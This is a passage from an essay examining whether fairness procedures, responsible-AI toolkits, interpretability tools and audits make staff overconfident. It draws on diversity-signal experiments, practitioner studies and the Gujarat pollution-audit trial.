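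Students rated the free-form interviews as fairer to minorities when the company had a diversity award, at 2.92 out of five compared with 2.63 without one (*d* = 0.26). The award made no difference to ratings of the standard interviews, which deserved more trust. Students still rated the standard interviews as fairer, but the award reduced the difference from *d* = 0.78 to *d* = 0.47.

Believing that a procedure was fairer did not always lead to supporting it. When the company had a diversity award, both white and minority students rated the free-form interviews as fairer, but only the white students were more willing to adopt them. Kirby and colleagues suggest that minority students may have wanted evidence of fair results before giving their support. Someone who compares only staff's willingness to use a system could miss such a difference between their beliefs and actions.

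### Managers at a "meritocratic" company

A company can also present itself as fair by saying that it rewards merit. In three experiments reported in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, Castilla and Benard (2010) gave employee profiles to 445 people with managerial experience and asked them to recommend bonuses, promotions and dismissals. When the company's stated values emphasised merit, participants gave a man a larger bonus than an equally qualified woman. The gap was not statistically significant when the company emphasised autonomy instead, according to a blog post about the research (The Mirror Inspires, *The paradox of meritocracy*, 2016).

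Quartz's explanation for the result is that managers who believe a system is fair stop scrutinising their own decisions. Castilla and Benard suggest something similar but say that testing the mechanism was beyond the scope of their study. They cite earlier experiments in which people were more likely to recommend a man for a job after rejecting sexist statements or after researchers had prompted them to feel objective. These experiments make the explanation plausible, but the bonuses do not show how confident the managers were, because a manager can pay a man more without becoming surer that the bonuses are fair.

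Castilla had earlier found that, at a large service organisation that used merit pay, women, ethnic minorities and employees born abroad received smaller pay rises than White men with the same performance scores. But his data began only after the organisation introduced merit pay, so he could not tell whether it had caused the gap or had failed to remove it. The experiments varied a company's stated values, so they could test whether emphasising merit can cause bias.

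### How large and reliable the effects are

The ten experiments on diversity measures by Kaiser, Brady, Kirby and their colleagues all found the predicted effect in some form. The effects tend to be smaller in the larger experiments.

| Experiment | People analysed | Increase in perceived fairness (*d*) | Decrease in belief in discrimination or support for a complaint (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award and interview plans (Kirby and colleagues) | 851 | 0.12 overall; 0.26 for free-form interviews | not measured |
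| Statement and promotion figures (Kaiser and colleagues) | 243 | 0.21 | not measured |
| Award and lawsuit (Brady and colleagues) | 238 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Statement and lawsuit (Kaiser and colleagues) | 150 | not measured | 0.39 |
| Training and lawsuit (Brady and colleagues) | 141 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Training and shortlist (Brady and colleagues) | 113 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Training and shortlist (Kaiser and colleagues) | 66 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
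| Award and lawsuit (Kaiser and colleagues) | 55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Own employer and complaint (Kaiser and colleagues) | 53 | not measured | 0.79 |
| Statement, training and pay (Kaiser and colleagues) | 39 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Part of this pattern may come from the materials. A training programme named after women's success is a stronger signal than one sentence in a news report. But the same pattern can appear when researchers publish mainly significant results. With about 20 people in each group, as in the pay experiment, *d* has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. A small experiment with a significant result will therefore report a large effect even if the true effect is modest. The three largest experiments suggest an effect of about 0.1 to 0.3 on perceived fairness, which is probably a better guide than the 0.7 found in some of the smaller ones.

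Most of the evidence also comes from connected research groups. Kaiser and Major helped write all three papers in the table, and Major also worked on the experiment with Latino students. The experiment in which women judged the shortlist was effectively a repeat of the men's, with the same materials and many of the same researchers. *Multicolored blindfolds* (Gündemir and Galinsky, 2017) reports three studies of whether policies that celebrate group differences can conceal racial discrimination. Wilkinson, summarising that research, explains that a policy of openness can imply that discrimination could not happen where the policy applies. A policy of treating everyone alike may make unequal treatment easier to notice, in which case a policy's wording may matter as well as its existence.

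Replications of related findings have had mixed results. Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues reported that signs of fairness increased trust among Black participants, but not White ones, when a company employed few minorities. FORRT's *Social identity contingencies*, a page in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat this result, and it failed. That experiment tested whether people would trust a company, while in those in the table, participants were mostly asked how the company treated others. The failure does not refute those experiments, but it shows that effects of this kind can depend on the sample or disappear on a second test. A large, preregistered replication by an independent team would give a better estimate of the effect's size.

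### When a procedure arouses suspicion

Signs of a fair procedure can also make people more suspicious. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that some people might assume a company introduced diversity measures because someone had sued it for discrimination. An organisation's behaviour can also contradict its message. *Show Don't Tell* (2020), a paper on the harm that "diversity dishonesty" does to minority workers, mentions a university that edited a Black student into the photograph on its admissions booklet. Someone who knew this would have reason to trust the university less.

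Kroeper, Williams and Murphy found that companies seemed less sincere when they deliberately misrepresented their gender diversity, and that women became more concerned about how such companies would treat them. FORRT records one replication, whose findings were mostly consistent with the original. People therefore seem to reject some favourable signals when they have evidence against them. The engineer might react the same way if she discovered that her company had labelled models "passed review" before the committee met.

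Some people also suspect that a programme meant to help one group is unfair to another. Kaiser, Dover and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity initiatives and white Americans' perceptions of racial victimhood*, found that White participants who learned of a company's diversity initiatives were more likely to think that the company discriminated against White people. In the interview experiment, by contrast, a diversity award did not change students' judgements of how fair the interviews were to White applicants. The same initiative could therefore increase confidence in a company's treatment of minorities while reducing confidence in its treatment of another group. Staff at an AI company might similarly take a safety review as evidence that a model will refuse dangerous requests, but suspect that it will refuse too many harmless ones.

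These findings limit the premise, because a procedure is more likely to raise confidence among people who know little about how it works and have no reason to distrust the company. That describes the engineer, who sees only the label, better than a colleague who took part in the review and watched the committee hurry through it. What staff know about their own reviews therefore matters as much as any general tendency to trust procedures.

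### From employers to AI companies

The experiments are most relevant when staff judge whether a product treats groups of people fairly. In the shortlist experiment, people judged whether a company treated equally qualified women fairly, and a named programme influenced their answers. An engineer could make the same inference about her hiring tool if it is labelled as having passed a fairness review. The likely mechanism is that people who don't know the results infer them from the presence of a procedure. This does not depend on whether a manager or a model chose the applicants. The effect should be stronger at an AI company, where the engineer may never see any hiring figures.

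The same mechanism could make staff slower to correct their mistakes. Complaints are one of the few ways that the people who built a system learn about bad outcomes. An engineer whose system has passed a review may find a rejected applicant's complaint less credible, and so discount evidence that should lower her confidence. Participants in several experiments discounted complaints in this way, although they usually had no evidence to settle whether the complaint was true. The interview experiment suggests that staff may also judge a weak review more generously because their company has won an award for responsible AI.

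In other ways, the experiments are less like AI development. Most participants read briefly about a company they had never heard of, and about half of those in the table were students who took part through their psychology courses. Their careers were not at stake, and they had nobody to question. An engineer can ask a reviewer what the committee checked, and she may face consequences if the tool fails. Those consequences could make her more careful, but a deadline or a valuable shareholding could make her more willing to believe the label. The closest comparison comes from only 53 managers, who judged a complaint as if it came from their own company.

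Fair-looking procedures may also influence professionals with more training and responsibility than the experiments' participants. Kaiser and colleagues cite research by Lauren Edelman and others on more than 1,000 American civil rights decisions over 35 years. Judges increasingly treated having diversity structures as evidence that employers were obeying the law, without asking whether the structures worked, even where they might have been only symbolic. But the research was observational, and the law and the lawyers' arguments also changed over time, so it cannot isolate the effect of the structures.

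The experiments offer only an analogy for technical safety. People can learn something about a company's intentions from a diversity statement, and intentions matter when they judge whether it discriminates. But a company can sincerely want a safe model without knowing whether the model would help with a cyberattack or is concealing its aims. An engineer who infers safety from a passed evaluation has to trust the testers' competence and methods as well as their good will, and none of the experiments on diversity measures varied competence. The wish to believe that one's own group earned its position also has no obvious counterpart when staff judge a dangerous capability, although they may have other reasons for wanting their model to be safe. The meritocracy experiments are a similarly loose analogy for reviewers who think of themselves as objective, because the mechanism behind the experimental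 results remains untested.

AI procedures may also deserve more trust than the measures in these experiments. A fairness test can find a fault and lead someone to fix it, whereas a statement of values tests nothing, so passing a fairness test justifies some increase in confidence. The experiments also measured agreement on rating scales, not how probable people thought a good outcome was. We therefore cannot tell from a rise from 4.33 to 4.63 whether the label would raise the engineer's confidence from 80% to the 90.5% that the hypothetical review justifies, or to 98.7%.

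## Responsible-AI procedures and daily work inside companies

Passing a fairness test is better evidence than a statement of values, but only if somebody runs the test properly and acts on the result. In many organisations, daily work no longer matches the formal procedures. Sociologists call this gap *decoupling*, and an engineer who sees only the label "passed review" cannot tell whether it exists.

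### Policy, practice and result

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why organisations set up departments, policies and procedures that contribute little to their work. They argued that organisations do this because outsiders expect it. An organisation with the expected structures finds it easier to win money, customers and official approval, whether or not the structures make it more effective. Following every official rule could also get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the structures formally in place and let staff do the job in their own way.

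Meyer and Rowan thought that such organisations avoid inspecting themselves closely because this could expose the gap, and that managers instead assume everyone is acting in good faith. At the engineer's company, a committee that trusts the fairness team has no obvious reason to repeat its test, and might offend colleagues by doing so. But their paper was theoretical and did not measure anyone's beliefs, and people can act as if they trust their colleagues' work while privately doubting it.

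Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between practice and result. Suppose a company requires a fairness test before every release. If a team that is behind schedule copies last year's figures into the form, its practice has departed from the policy. If the team runs the test every time but compares only selection rates, its practice matches the policy, but the result may still be unfair.

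The two gaps can make different people too confident. The team that copied the figures knows what it did, so only the committee and the engineer are likely to be too confident. When a team faithfully runs a test that measures the wrong thing, its own members can be too confident as well. Bromley and Powell argue that gaps between practice and result have become more common, because outside scrutiny pushes organisations to do what their policies require even when the effects are hard to measure. If they are right, a company could enforce its fairness policy more strictly and make its staff more confident without making its products much fairer.

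Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to anti-discrimination law and how American judges came to accept diversity structures as evidence of obeying it. The law did not specify what employers had to do, so they created policies, complaint procedures and specialist offices. *Symbolic compliance* means having structures that show commitment to a rule but do not necessarily achieve its purpose. A complaints office, for example, may impress a judge and still help an employee who has suffered discrimination.

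Deng and colleagues, who reviewed studies of AI practitioners, suggest that a similar process may already be under way in responsible AI, and note that Waldman observed one in corporate privacy work. This would explain why a company might keep a weak procedure, but it would not show that the staff believe in the procedure, since a compliance officer may know that a form exists mainly to satisfy a regulator.

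### From improvisation to routine

In many of the review's earlier studies, published between 2019 and 2022, developers had often not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until researchers raised the subject, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Developers sometimes found biases by chance. Some companies told staff to respond to public scandals instead of looking for harmful bias themselves. Staff with no fairness procedure could still be too confident in their products, but a procedure could not have caused that confidence.

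Studies published since 2023 report that some teams now have dedicated pipelines for fairness testing and consider biases in the training data while they are still deciding what a model should predict. Companies have turned statements of principle into mandatory checklists and internal audits, and have set up steering committees to apply them. Some also require AI tools to meet risk thresholds before deployment. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This comparison is more informative than most because the other evidence of change comes largely from different people at different companies.

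Such changes should narrow the gap between policy and practice. Whether they also improve results depends partly on what the company rewards. Deng and colleagues report that some practitioners' performance targets now include producing high-quality documentation. Practitioners could meet that target even if nobody used the documentation to improve a product.

Practitioners increasingly record outcomes directly, building internal databases of incidents that users report and failures in deployed models. If the engineer found several complaints from rejected applicants in such a database, she would learn something she could not learn from a "passed" label. She would learn less from finding no complaints, because complaints reveal only some faults.

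The review covers studies published up to August 2025, most of them about models that predict or classify. Deng and colleagues do not know how far the findings apply to companies that build generative AI, where products change quickly and people use them for many unforeseen purposes.

### Shortages of knowledge, time and suitable tools

More than 120 of the 161 studies found that practitioners lacked expertise they needed, even when responsible AI was part of their job. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and colleagues asked practitioners to think aloud while they worked with toolkits such as Fairlearn. Some participants tried to reduce bias by removing the applicant's or patient's sex from the data.

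Removing applicants' sex from the training data would probably not stop the engineer's hiring tool from treating men and women differently, because a model can often infer sex from other details, such as a career break or membership of a women's sports team. If the developers also removed it from their test data, they could no longer compare results for the two groups, so a plausible procedure would have made the fault harder to find.

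Practitioners in many studies also had to fit their evaluations into schedules and budgets set by product teams, and managers often resisted requests for more money or a later launch. Some practitioners could do only superficial checks for bias, which may get the same label as thorough ones.

A few studies in finance, human resources and healthcare found the practices closest to what Meyer and Rowan described. Organisations in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal their commitment, but rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people with the right skills. Testing remained improvised despite pressure from regulators. The engineer's hiring tool is used in human resources, so she has some reason to ask who ran the test and how.

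Even skilled staff with enough time may lack suitable tools. More than 100 studies describe guidelines and tools as too abstract for development work, and in one survey of over 1,000 senior executives, companies were still struggling to apply published guidelines. Most fairness toolkits examine a model's predictions and offer less help with earlier decisions, such as how to label the data, or with a chatbot's behaviour. A test designed for yes-or-no decisions might assess the engineer's shortlist reasonably well without measuring how politely the model writes to different applicants.

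Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, summarise earlier interviews which found that practitioners sometimes inappropriately redefined what they were modelling so that an existing toolkit could handle it. For example, a team might convert a ranking of job applicants into a list of "suitable" and "unsuitable" ones, test the list for fairness, and then release the untested ranking. Even if the list passed, recruiters who read only the top of the ranking could still see very few women.

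Staff can also change the procedure to suit the problem. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist, because general-purpose checklists can lack the detail people need to use them. Deng and colleagues report that data scientists and product managers rewrote the checklist's items and built them into their existing work. If the new items address the product's real risks, this is the opposite of decoupling. But staff can also make an item easier when they rewrite it, and the completed checklist may not show whether they did.

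These shortages make procedures less reliable, which supports the argument's third premise, that a procedure provides too little evidence to justify people's confidence. They do not show how confident people are, since a tester who knows she rushed may trust her own result less. Two studies provide more direct evidence because researchers observed how practitioners used particular tools and what those practitioners concluded.

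### Data scientists and explanations they trusted

An interpretability tool shows which pieces of information influenced a model's predictions and by how much. A data scientist might use one to check whether a hiring model relies on work experience or on an applicant's postcode. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether such tools helped data scientists notice faults in a model and its data.

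The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems they had met at work. They then recreated those problems in 1994 census data and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven employees of a large technology company each examined a model with one of two common tools. The researchers asked questions designed to draw out each problem, and counted it as noticed if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion or asked for more testing.

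| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set the age of 10% of high earners to 38 | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees several different labels | 1 |
| Repeated information | Recorded education in two ways | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
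| Too little evidence | Asked how to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

Participants did much better on the last two problems, but the questions largely pointed those out. The other four were hidden in the data, and participants noticed them in 11 of 44 cases, or 25%. If data scientists caught real faults at that rate and never raised a false alarm, a report from one of them of no faults would multiply the odds that the data were sound by only 1.3. A data scientist who knew the data well might do better, so the 25% figure is weak evidence of detection rates in normal work.

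On a scale from one to seven, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Setting so many high earners' ages to 38 had made the model's predictions jump at that age. One participant saw the jump, admitted not knowing the reason and still decided that it "makes sense". Another ran more checks on age, concluded that everything was fine and rated both kinds of confidence at seven.

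These ratings are not probabilities, so they cannot show how far confidence exceeded accuracy. People may also have understood a chart correctly without noticing that the data behind it were wrong. But the participant who accepted the jump at 38 saw a sign of a fault and explained it away, which is stronger evidence of misplaced trust than a high rating alone.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Half saw normal charts, and the other half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the information the model used least appeared to matter most. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. The content of the charts therefore affected their judgement, and the mere presence of a chart did not reassure everyone.

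The rearranged charts had no detectable effect on how ready people thought the model was for deployment, or on how many voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across all groups, 18% rated the model's readiness low and 14% were neutral, so about two thirds thought it was ready. One participant who saw a rearranged chart wrote that its account of a high earner "makes actual sense". More experienced data scientists were less inclined to recommend deployment after seeing nonsensical explanations.

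Many people who favoured deployment relied on intuition or on the model's accuracy, so the tool may not have persuaded them. Kaur and colleagues also did not include a group that worked without a tool. Their survey shows that people can miss serious faults in an explanation, but it cannot show whether having an explanation made them more confident.

Deng and colleagues cite four later studies, from 2023 to 2025, in which practitioners made similar mistakes, misinterpreting or over-trusting tools, mostly interpretability tools. They also cite evidence of people mistrusting such tools. Two of the 11 participants whom Kaur and colleagues observed made little use of their tool because it did not explain enough. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), by contrast, most of the ten practitioners successfully answered questions with a different tool, although they struggled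 with some of the underlying concepts. A tool's design and the training that comes with it may therefore matter a great deal. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who used one of the two tools read its charts more accurately than those who used the other, and found the work easier.

### Developers and fairness toolkits

Balayn and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners in 2022, 20 of whom had used Fairlearn or AIF360, a similar toolkit from IBM. Each considered how to build a model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. The experienced users had access to the toolkit they knew best. The ten newcomers did this task without a toolkit, then took a short tutorial and used one on a second healthcare problem.

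Twelve of the 30 people ran all the fairness metrics available in the toolkits without considering what each measured or whether it suited the problem. They declared a model satisfactory when certain metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values. Six of the ten people with no experience of fairness work did this, compared with four of nine with some experience and two of 11 with a lot.

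More experience may protect people from trusting a toolkit too much, but the groups were small. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the least and most experienced groups would still appear about 8% of the time. The gap could also arise because people who distrust simple answers are more likely to stay in fairness work.

Running many metrics can help a developer find different kinds of unfairness, but it becomes misleading if she relies on whichever result looks good. Suppose a toolkit offers five metrics, and a seriously unfair model passes each of them 30% of the time while a fair one passes each 95% of the time. If the developer chooses one metric in advance, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is fair by about 3.2. If she accepts any model that passes at least one of the five, and the results are independent, 83% of unfair models pass and a pass multiplies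 the odds by only 1.2. Real metrics overlap, so accepting any pass would usually weaken the evidence less than this.

Deng and colleagues describe the participants in Balayn and colleagues' study as attempting to "falsely justify" a model's fairness, but the reported behaviour could also have a more innocent explanation. Participants may have sincerely believed that a model was fair because they thought any metric in a respected toolkit would do. One participant, for example, said that he had "faith" in a toolkit as long as it implemented the techniques correctly. Someone who deliberately picked a flattering metric, by contrast, would know that the result was weak and would be misleading others without being overconfident herself.

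The same participant said that the toolkit had not changed his view, because he already believed in the techniques. If he was too confident, his earlier beliefs may have been the cause, and the toolkit may only have given him a way to act on them. Researchers who observed him only after he had used the toolkit could easily have blamed it.

Many practitioners did not trust the toolkits in this way. More than half of the more experienced ones raised concerns, for example that people would use the metrics without knowing their definitions. All ten participants who had learned about fairness through contact with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the problem. Half of those who had learned mainly from the code looked at every metric without considering what it meant. This suggests that conversation can teach people to question a toolkit, though people who were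 already critical may have sought out that contact.

Some practitioners worried that toolkits would draw attention away from harms that no fairness metric covers, such as using a model for a purpose that is wrong in itself. Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits made participants think more or less about such harms.

### Misreading a tool and trusting a procedure

A developer can be too confident because she misreads a result or because she trusts the procedure that produced it. She misreads a fairness test if she thinks equal selection rates mean that qualified men and women have equal chances. She trusts the procedure too much if she knows what the test measures but believes that a model with a completed fairness review must be fair in other ways too. Better training could correct the misreading, but it would help less in the second case, where she already understands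 the test.

Developers who misread a fairness tool do not always become overconfident. They may mistake a harmless difference between groups for discrimination and reject a sound model. The claim that procedures make staff too confident is mostly about the opposite error, accepting a flawed model, so evidence that people misunderstand a tool is not enough to establish it.

Several participants in the study by Kaur and colleagues misread charts or data; one, for example, accepted the unexplained jump at age 38. Others relied on the tool's reputation. One who did not fully understand the tool said that, since it was publicly available, it "must be doing something right". The engineer might reason similarly from the label, taking other people's acceptance of a procedure as evidence that it works. Such acceptance is some evidence, but thousands of people can download a tool without any of them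 checking that it finds the faults in a particular model.

An analyst's mistake can also make a colleague overconfident. If an analyst misreads a fairness chart and reports no serious bias, an engineer who later sees "passed review" will be too confident if she thinks such reviews rarely miss a fault, even though she has misread nothing herself. Studies of individual tool users are therefore better evidence that procedures are unreliable than that completing a procedure makes other people more confident.

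An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could plant faults in a set of models and give some developers no fairness results, some the full results and some only a note that a colleague had completed the test, then ask each developer how likely each model was to be sound. If the note alone raised confidence by more than the test's detection rate warranted, trust in the procedure would be the cause. If only the developers who saw the full results became too confident, the cause would more likely be that they misread those results.

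### Usability and effectiveness

Staff could judge how much to trust a responsible-AI tool, such as a software toolkit, design guide or documentation method, if somebody had measured its effect. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined whether evaluators had measured such effects. It analysed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 tools.

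The usability of a responsible-AI tool is how easily people can use it, and its effectiveness is how far using it causes the result its designers want. A usability study of a fairness toolkit might test whether developers can find a metric and understand the chart. An effectiveness study would test whether hiring systems treat qualified women better when teams use the toolkit than when similar teams do not. Most of the evaluations reviewed were small qualitative studies of usability in laboratory settings, and did not test whether the tool changed AI development as its designers intended.

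Berman and colleagues looked only at public documents, so their findings do not show that the tools fail, and companies may have evaluated them privately. But an engineer who chooses a tool from the published evidence will usually learn much more about whether other people could use it than about whether it made their products fairer. A good usability score could mislead her if she took it as a sign that the tool works. One data scientist in the study by Kaur and colleagues said that a tool's charts seemed very transparent, which "makes me trust it more", but still accepted the false pattern at age 38 in the data.

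The effectiveness of responsible-AI procedures is hard to measure. For instance, to tell whether a method for documenting datasets prevents misuse of data, a company would need to know how often misuse occurred before and after adopting it. People also disagree about how to define fairness. Berman and colleagues add that researchers who design software often feel they must include a usability study to get their work published, even when the study does not test their main claim.

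Other fields have faced similar problems. The United States Department of Education created the What Works Clearinghouse to assess evidence about teaching methods, even though schools differ and many things besides a new curriculum affect pupils' results. Berman and colleagues recommend that responsible-AI researchers develop shared standards too. They have built responsible-AI tools themselves and warn that demanding too much evaluation could discourage new ideas. They still consider usability studies worthwhile, since a tool that nobody can use will not improve a product. Good evidence that a tool works could also help advocates persuade companies to adopt it.

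### What the procedures replaced

Before companies had these procedures, many practitioners did no fairness testing and kept few records, so even a superficial test might find something they would have missed. Practitioners say open-source toolkits make fairness work much easier to start because they no longer have to write all the code themselves. Boyd (2021), one of the studies in the review, reports that datasheets help engineers notice and understand ethical problems in training data.

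Few of the newcomers whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed thought of fairness without prompting in their first task, before they learned about a toolkit. In the second task, after learning about it, they discussed how the model's results could be unfair and how to choose between fairness metrics, though sometimes superficially. One said they had realised, from seeing how the toolkit worked, that bias could come from sources other than the dataset. For these people, the toolkit seems to have raised doubts about their models rather than given false reassurance.

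The toolkit may not account for the whole effect, because the newcomers had also taken a tutorial and answered the interviewer's questions. Some thought the discussion had taught them more than the software. A comparison with newcomers who had the same discussion without a toolkit would help separate the effects. Companies could still benefit from using both a toolkit and discussion, for example by having developers explain their choice of metric to someone outside the team.

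Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, dispute the common view that responsible AI has a gap between principles and practice. Deng and colleagues cite Ruster and Davis's study as evidence that practitioners use toolkits and documentation and adapt public guidance to their own work, but also that companies put engineers on model development first, which leaves less capacity for fairness testing. Staff can thus take principles seriously and still have too little time to apply them fully. Even if critics have exaggerated the gap, the practice may not produce fair results.

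Procedures can improve products and still leave staff overconfident. In the hypothetical company where 200 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault, suppose there was at first no review, and staff were 99% sure that each system was sound because they had never thought about fairness. They were overconfident by 19 percentage points. The company then tells them that one system in five is faulty, and introduces a review that catches 40% of the faulty systems and passes 95% of the sound ones. Staff believe the one-in-five figure but think the review catches 90% of the faulty systems. The company now releases 120 faulty systems instead of 200. Staff are about 97% sure that each system that passes is sound, when 86% would be right, so they are still overconfident, by 11 points.

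The effect of a procedure on overconfidence depends on what people believed before it existed. If the staff had known from the start that one system in five was faulty, and had been 80% sure that each one worked, the same review would have improved the products but made the staff's judgement worse. Some developers in the early studies thought their work raised no fairness issues at all, and even a weak procedure may have given them a useful warning.

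## Audits and the comfort they give

A company that doubts its own fairness tests can ask an outside firm to audit its model. Most people would expect an engineer to be more confident in a model audited by an independent firm than in one reviewed only by her colleagues. How much more confident she should be depends on what the auditor examined and who paid for the audit.

### What an audit can establish

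An auditor checks something against a criterion, usually by examining a sample, and reports whether it conforms. In a financial audit, the criterion is a set of accounting rules. Finding that a company's accounts follow the rules does not show that the company is well run or that its shares are worth buying. Auditors of algorithms also need criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) derives a set from New York City's law on hiring tools and warns that purely mathematical measures of bias are not enough to prevent discrimination.

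The sample also limits what the auditor can conclude. If she draws 60 decisions at random and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all decisions contain an error. But this holds only for the period she sampled and the kinds of error she can recognise.

Auditors vary in how independent they are. An auditor may be a company employee, a firm the company hires, or a firm a regulator assigns. A more independent auditor has less reason to hide a bad result but may still use the wrong criterion.

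An audit of the engineer's hiring tool, done by a firm that the employer chose and paid, might therefore find that the tool shortlisted men and women at similar rates last year. Her colleagues may shorten this to "audited for bias", which leaves out who paid for the audit, what it measured and what period it covered. She would need those details to judge how much the audit is worth.

### Auditing the controls

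An auditor cannot recheck every transaction in a large company, so she often examines its internal controls, the rules and checks by which the company supervises itself. Instead of tracing every payment, for example, she might confirm that two managers have to approve each one. Power (1999) argues in *The Audit Society* that political demands for accountability spread auditing far beyond company accounts, and that internal control systems took on an important public role as a result. Organisations increasingly presented their performance in forms that auditors could inspect. Power thinks people expect more of audits than auditors can deliver, and he questions the way audits produce assurance.

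At the engineer's company, an auditor of this kind might confirm that every released model had a signed fairness review. But if the reviewers compared only selection rates, the auditor would not learn whether qualified women reached the shortlist.

Auditing a control can still justify some extra confidence. In the hypothetical company where one system in five has a serious fault, a system that passes a genuine review has a 9.5% chance of a fault, and one that passes a ceremony has a 20% chance. If the engineer thinks there is a one in four chance that the reviews are a ceremony, she should put the chance of a fault in a passed system at 12.5%. If an auditor convinces her that the reviews are genuine, she should lower it to 9.5%. A more thorough audit of whether the reviews take place cannot lower the figure further, because the reviews themselves miss 40% of faults.

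Auditors also have to decide when they have seen enough evidence. Brian Pentland studied audit teams for *Getting Comfortable with the Numbers* (1993). The teams could rarely prove that a set of accounts was right, so they talked about whether they felt comfortable with the figures. Pentland describes this comfort as partly emotional and produced through routine. Junior staff sign for the tests they carry out, and their seniors rely on those signatures when they sign in turn. Investors who use the accounts then rely on a feeling that began with the junior staff.

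An experienced auditor's discomfort can be useful because it may lead her to run another test. Pentland's study is evidence of how confidence can pass along a chain of people who did not see the original records, like the chain behind the engineer's label. He did not measure whether the auditors were more comfortable than their evidence justified.

Power's argument has attracted criticism, including Humphrey and Owen's *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit* (2000), a review they meant to be constructive. One difficulty is that "audit" can cover anything from a bank reconciliation to an inspection of a university department, and a weakness in one may not exist in the other. Financial auditors also test some transactions directly, so checking the controls does not always replace checking what they control. A good control system may even be better evidence than a small sample of results, especially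 when serious failures are rare.

It is also hard to see why organisations would keep extending audits if audits mostly harmed them. They might do so because outsiders demand it, as Meyer and Rowan suggested, or because audits work better than Power believes. His theory cannot establish how often auditors miss serious problems or how much anyone believes their reports. A field experiment in India measured the miss rate directly.

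### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its emissions and reports to the state's pollution control board. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years running, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certification. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. An audit was priced at about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

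Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with the board's help. They studied 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them in a reformed scheme with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
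- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked some plants in the ordinary scheme. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention.

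| Result near the end of the second year | Ordinary scheme | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings in the same range, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between auditors' and engineers' share of passing readings, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both schemes at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed scheme, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining that scheme.

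A passing report was much stronger evidence under the reformed scheme. According to the engineers, about 56% of readings at the ordinary plants were within the limits. If that share was the same in both groups, and auditors never reported a clean reading as too high, a passing report should have raised a reader's confidence that a reading was within the limits from 56% to only 66% in the ordinary scheme, but to 91% in the reformed one. The two reports would have looked the same to someone who did not know how the auditors were paid.

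Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few ordinary plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

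The board's penalties probably explain this. Plants slightly above a limit rarely received a closure warning or lost their water or electricity, but plants at more than ten times the limit did in over 70% of cases. The plants that cleaned up were the ones most likely to be penalized after an honest report. This suggests that better audits improve outcomes mainly when somebody acts on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They argue that the reforms depended on one another. Without rechecks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks.

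The trial supports the claim that audits can be weak evidence more than it supports the claim about overconfidence. Before it began, the regulators, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the existing audits were unreliable, and the board's review of them was mostly a formality. The audits were often false, but they did not mislead the people closest to them. Outsiders would have been most at risk of false comfort. For example, a customer might have known only that a plant passed its audit every year.

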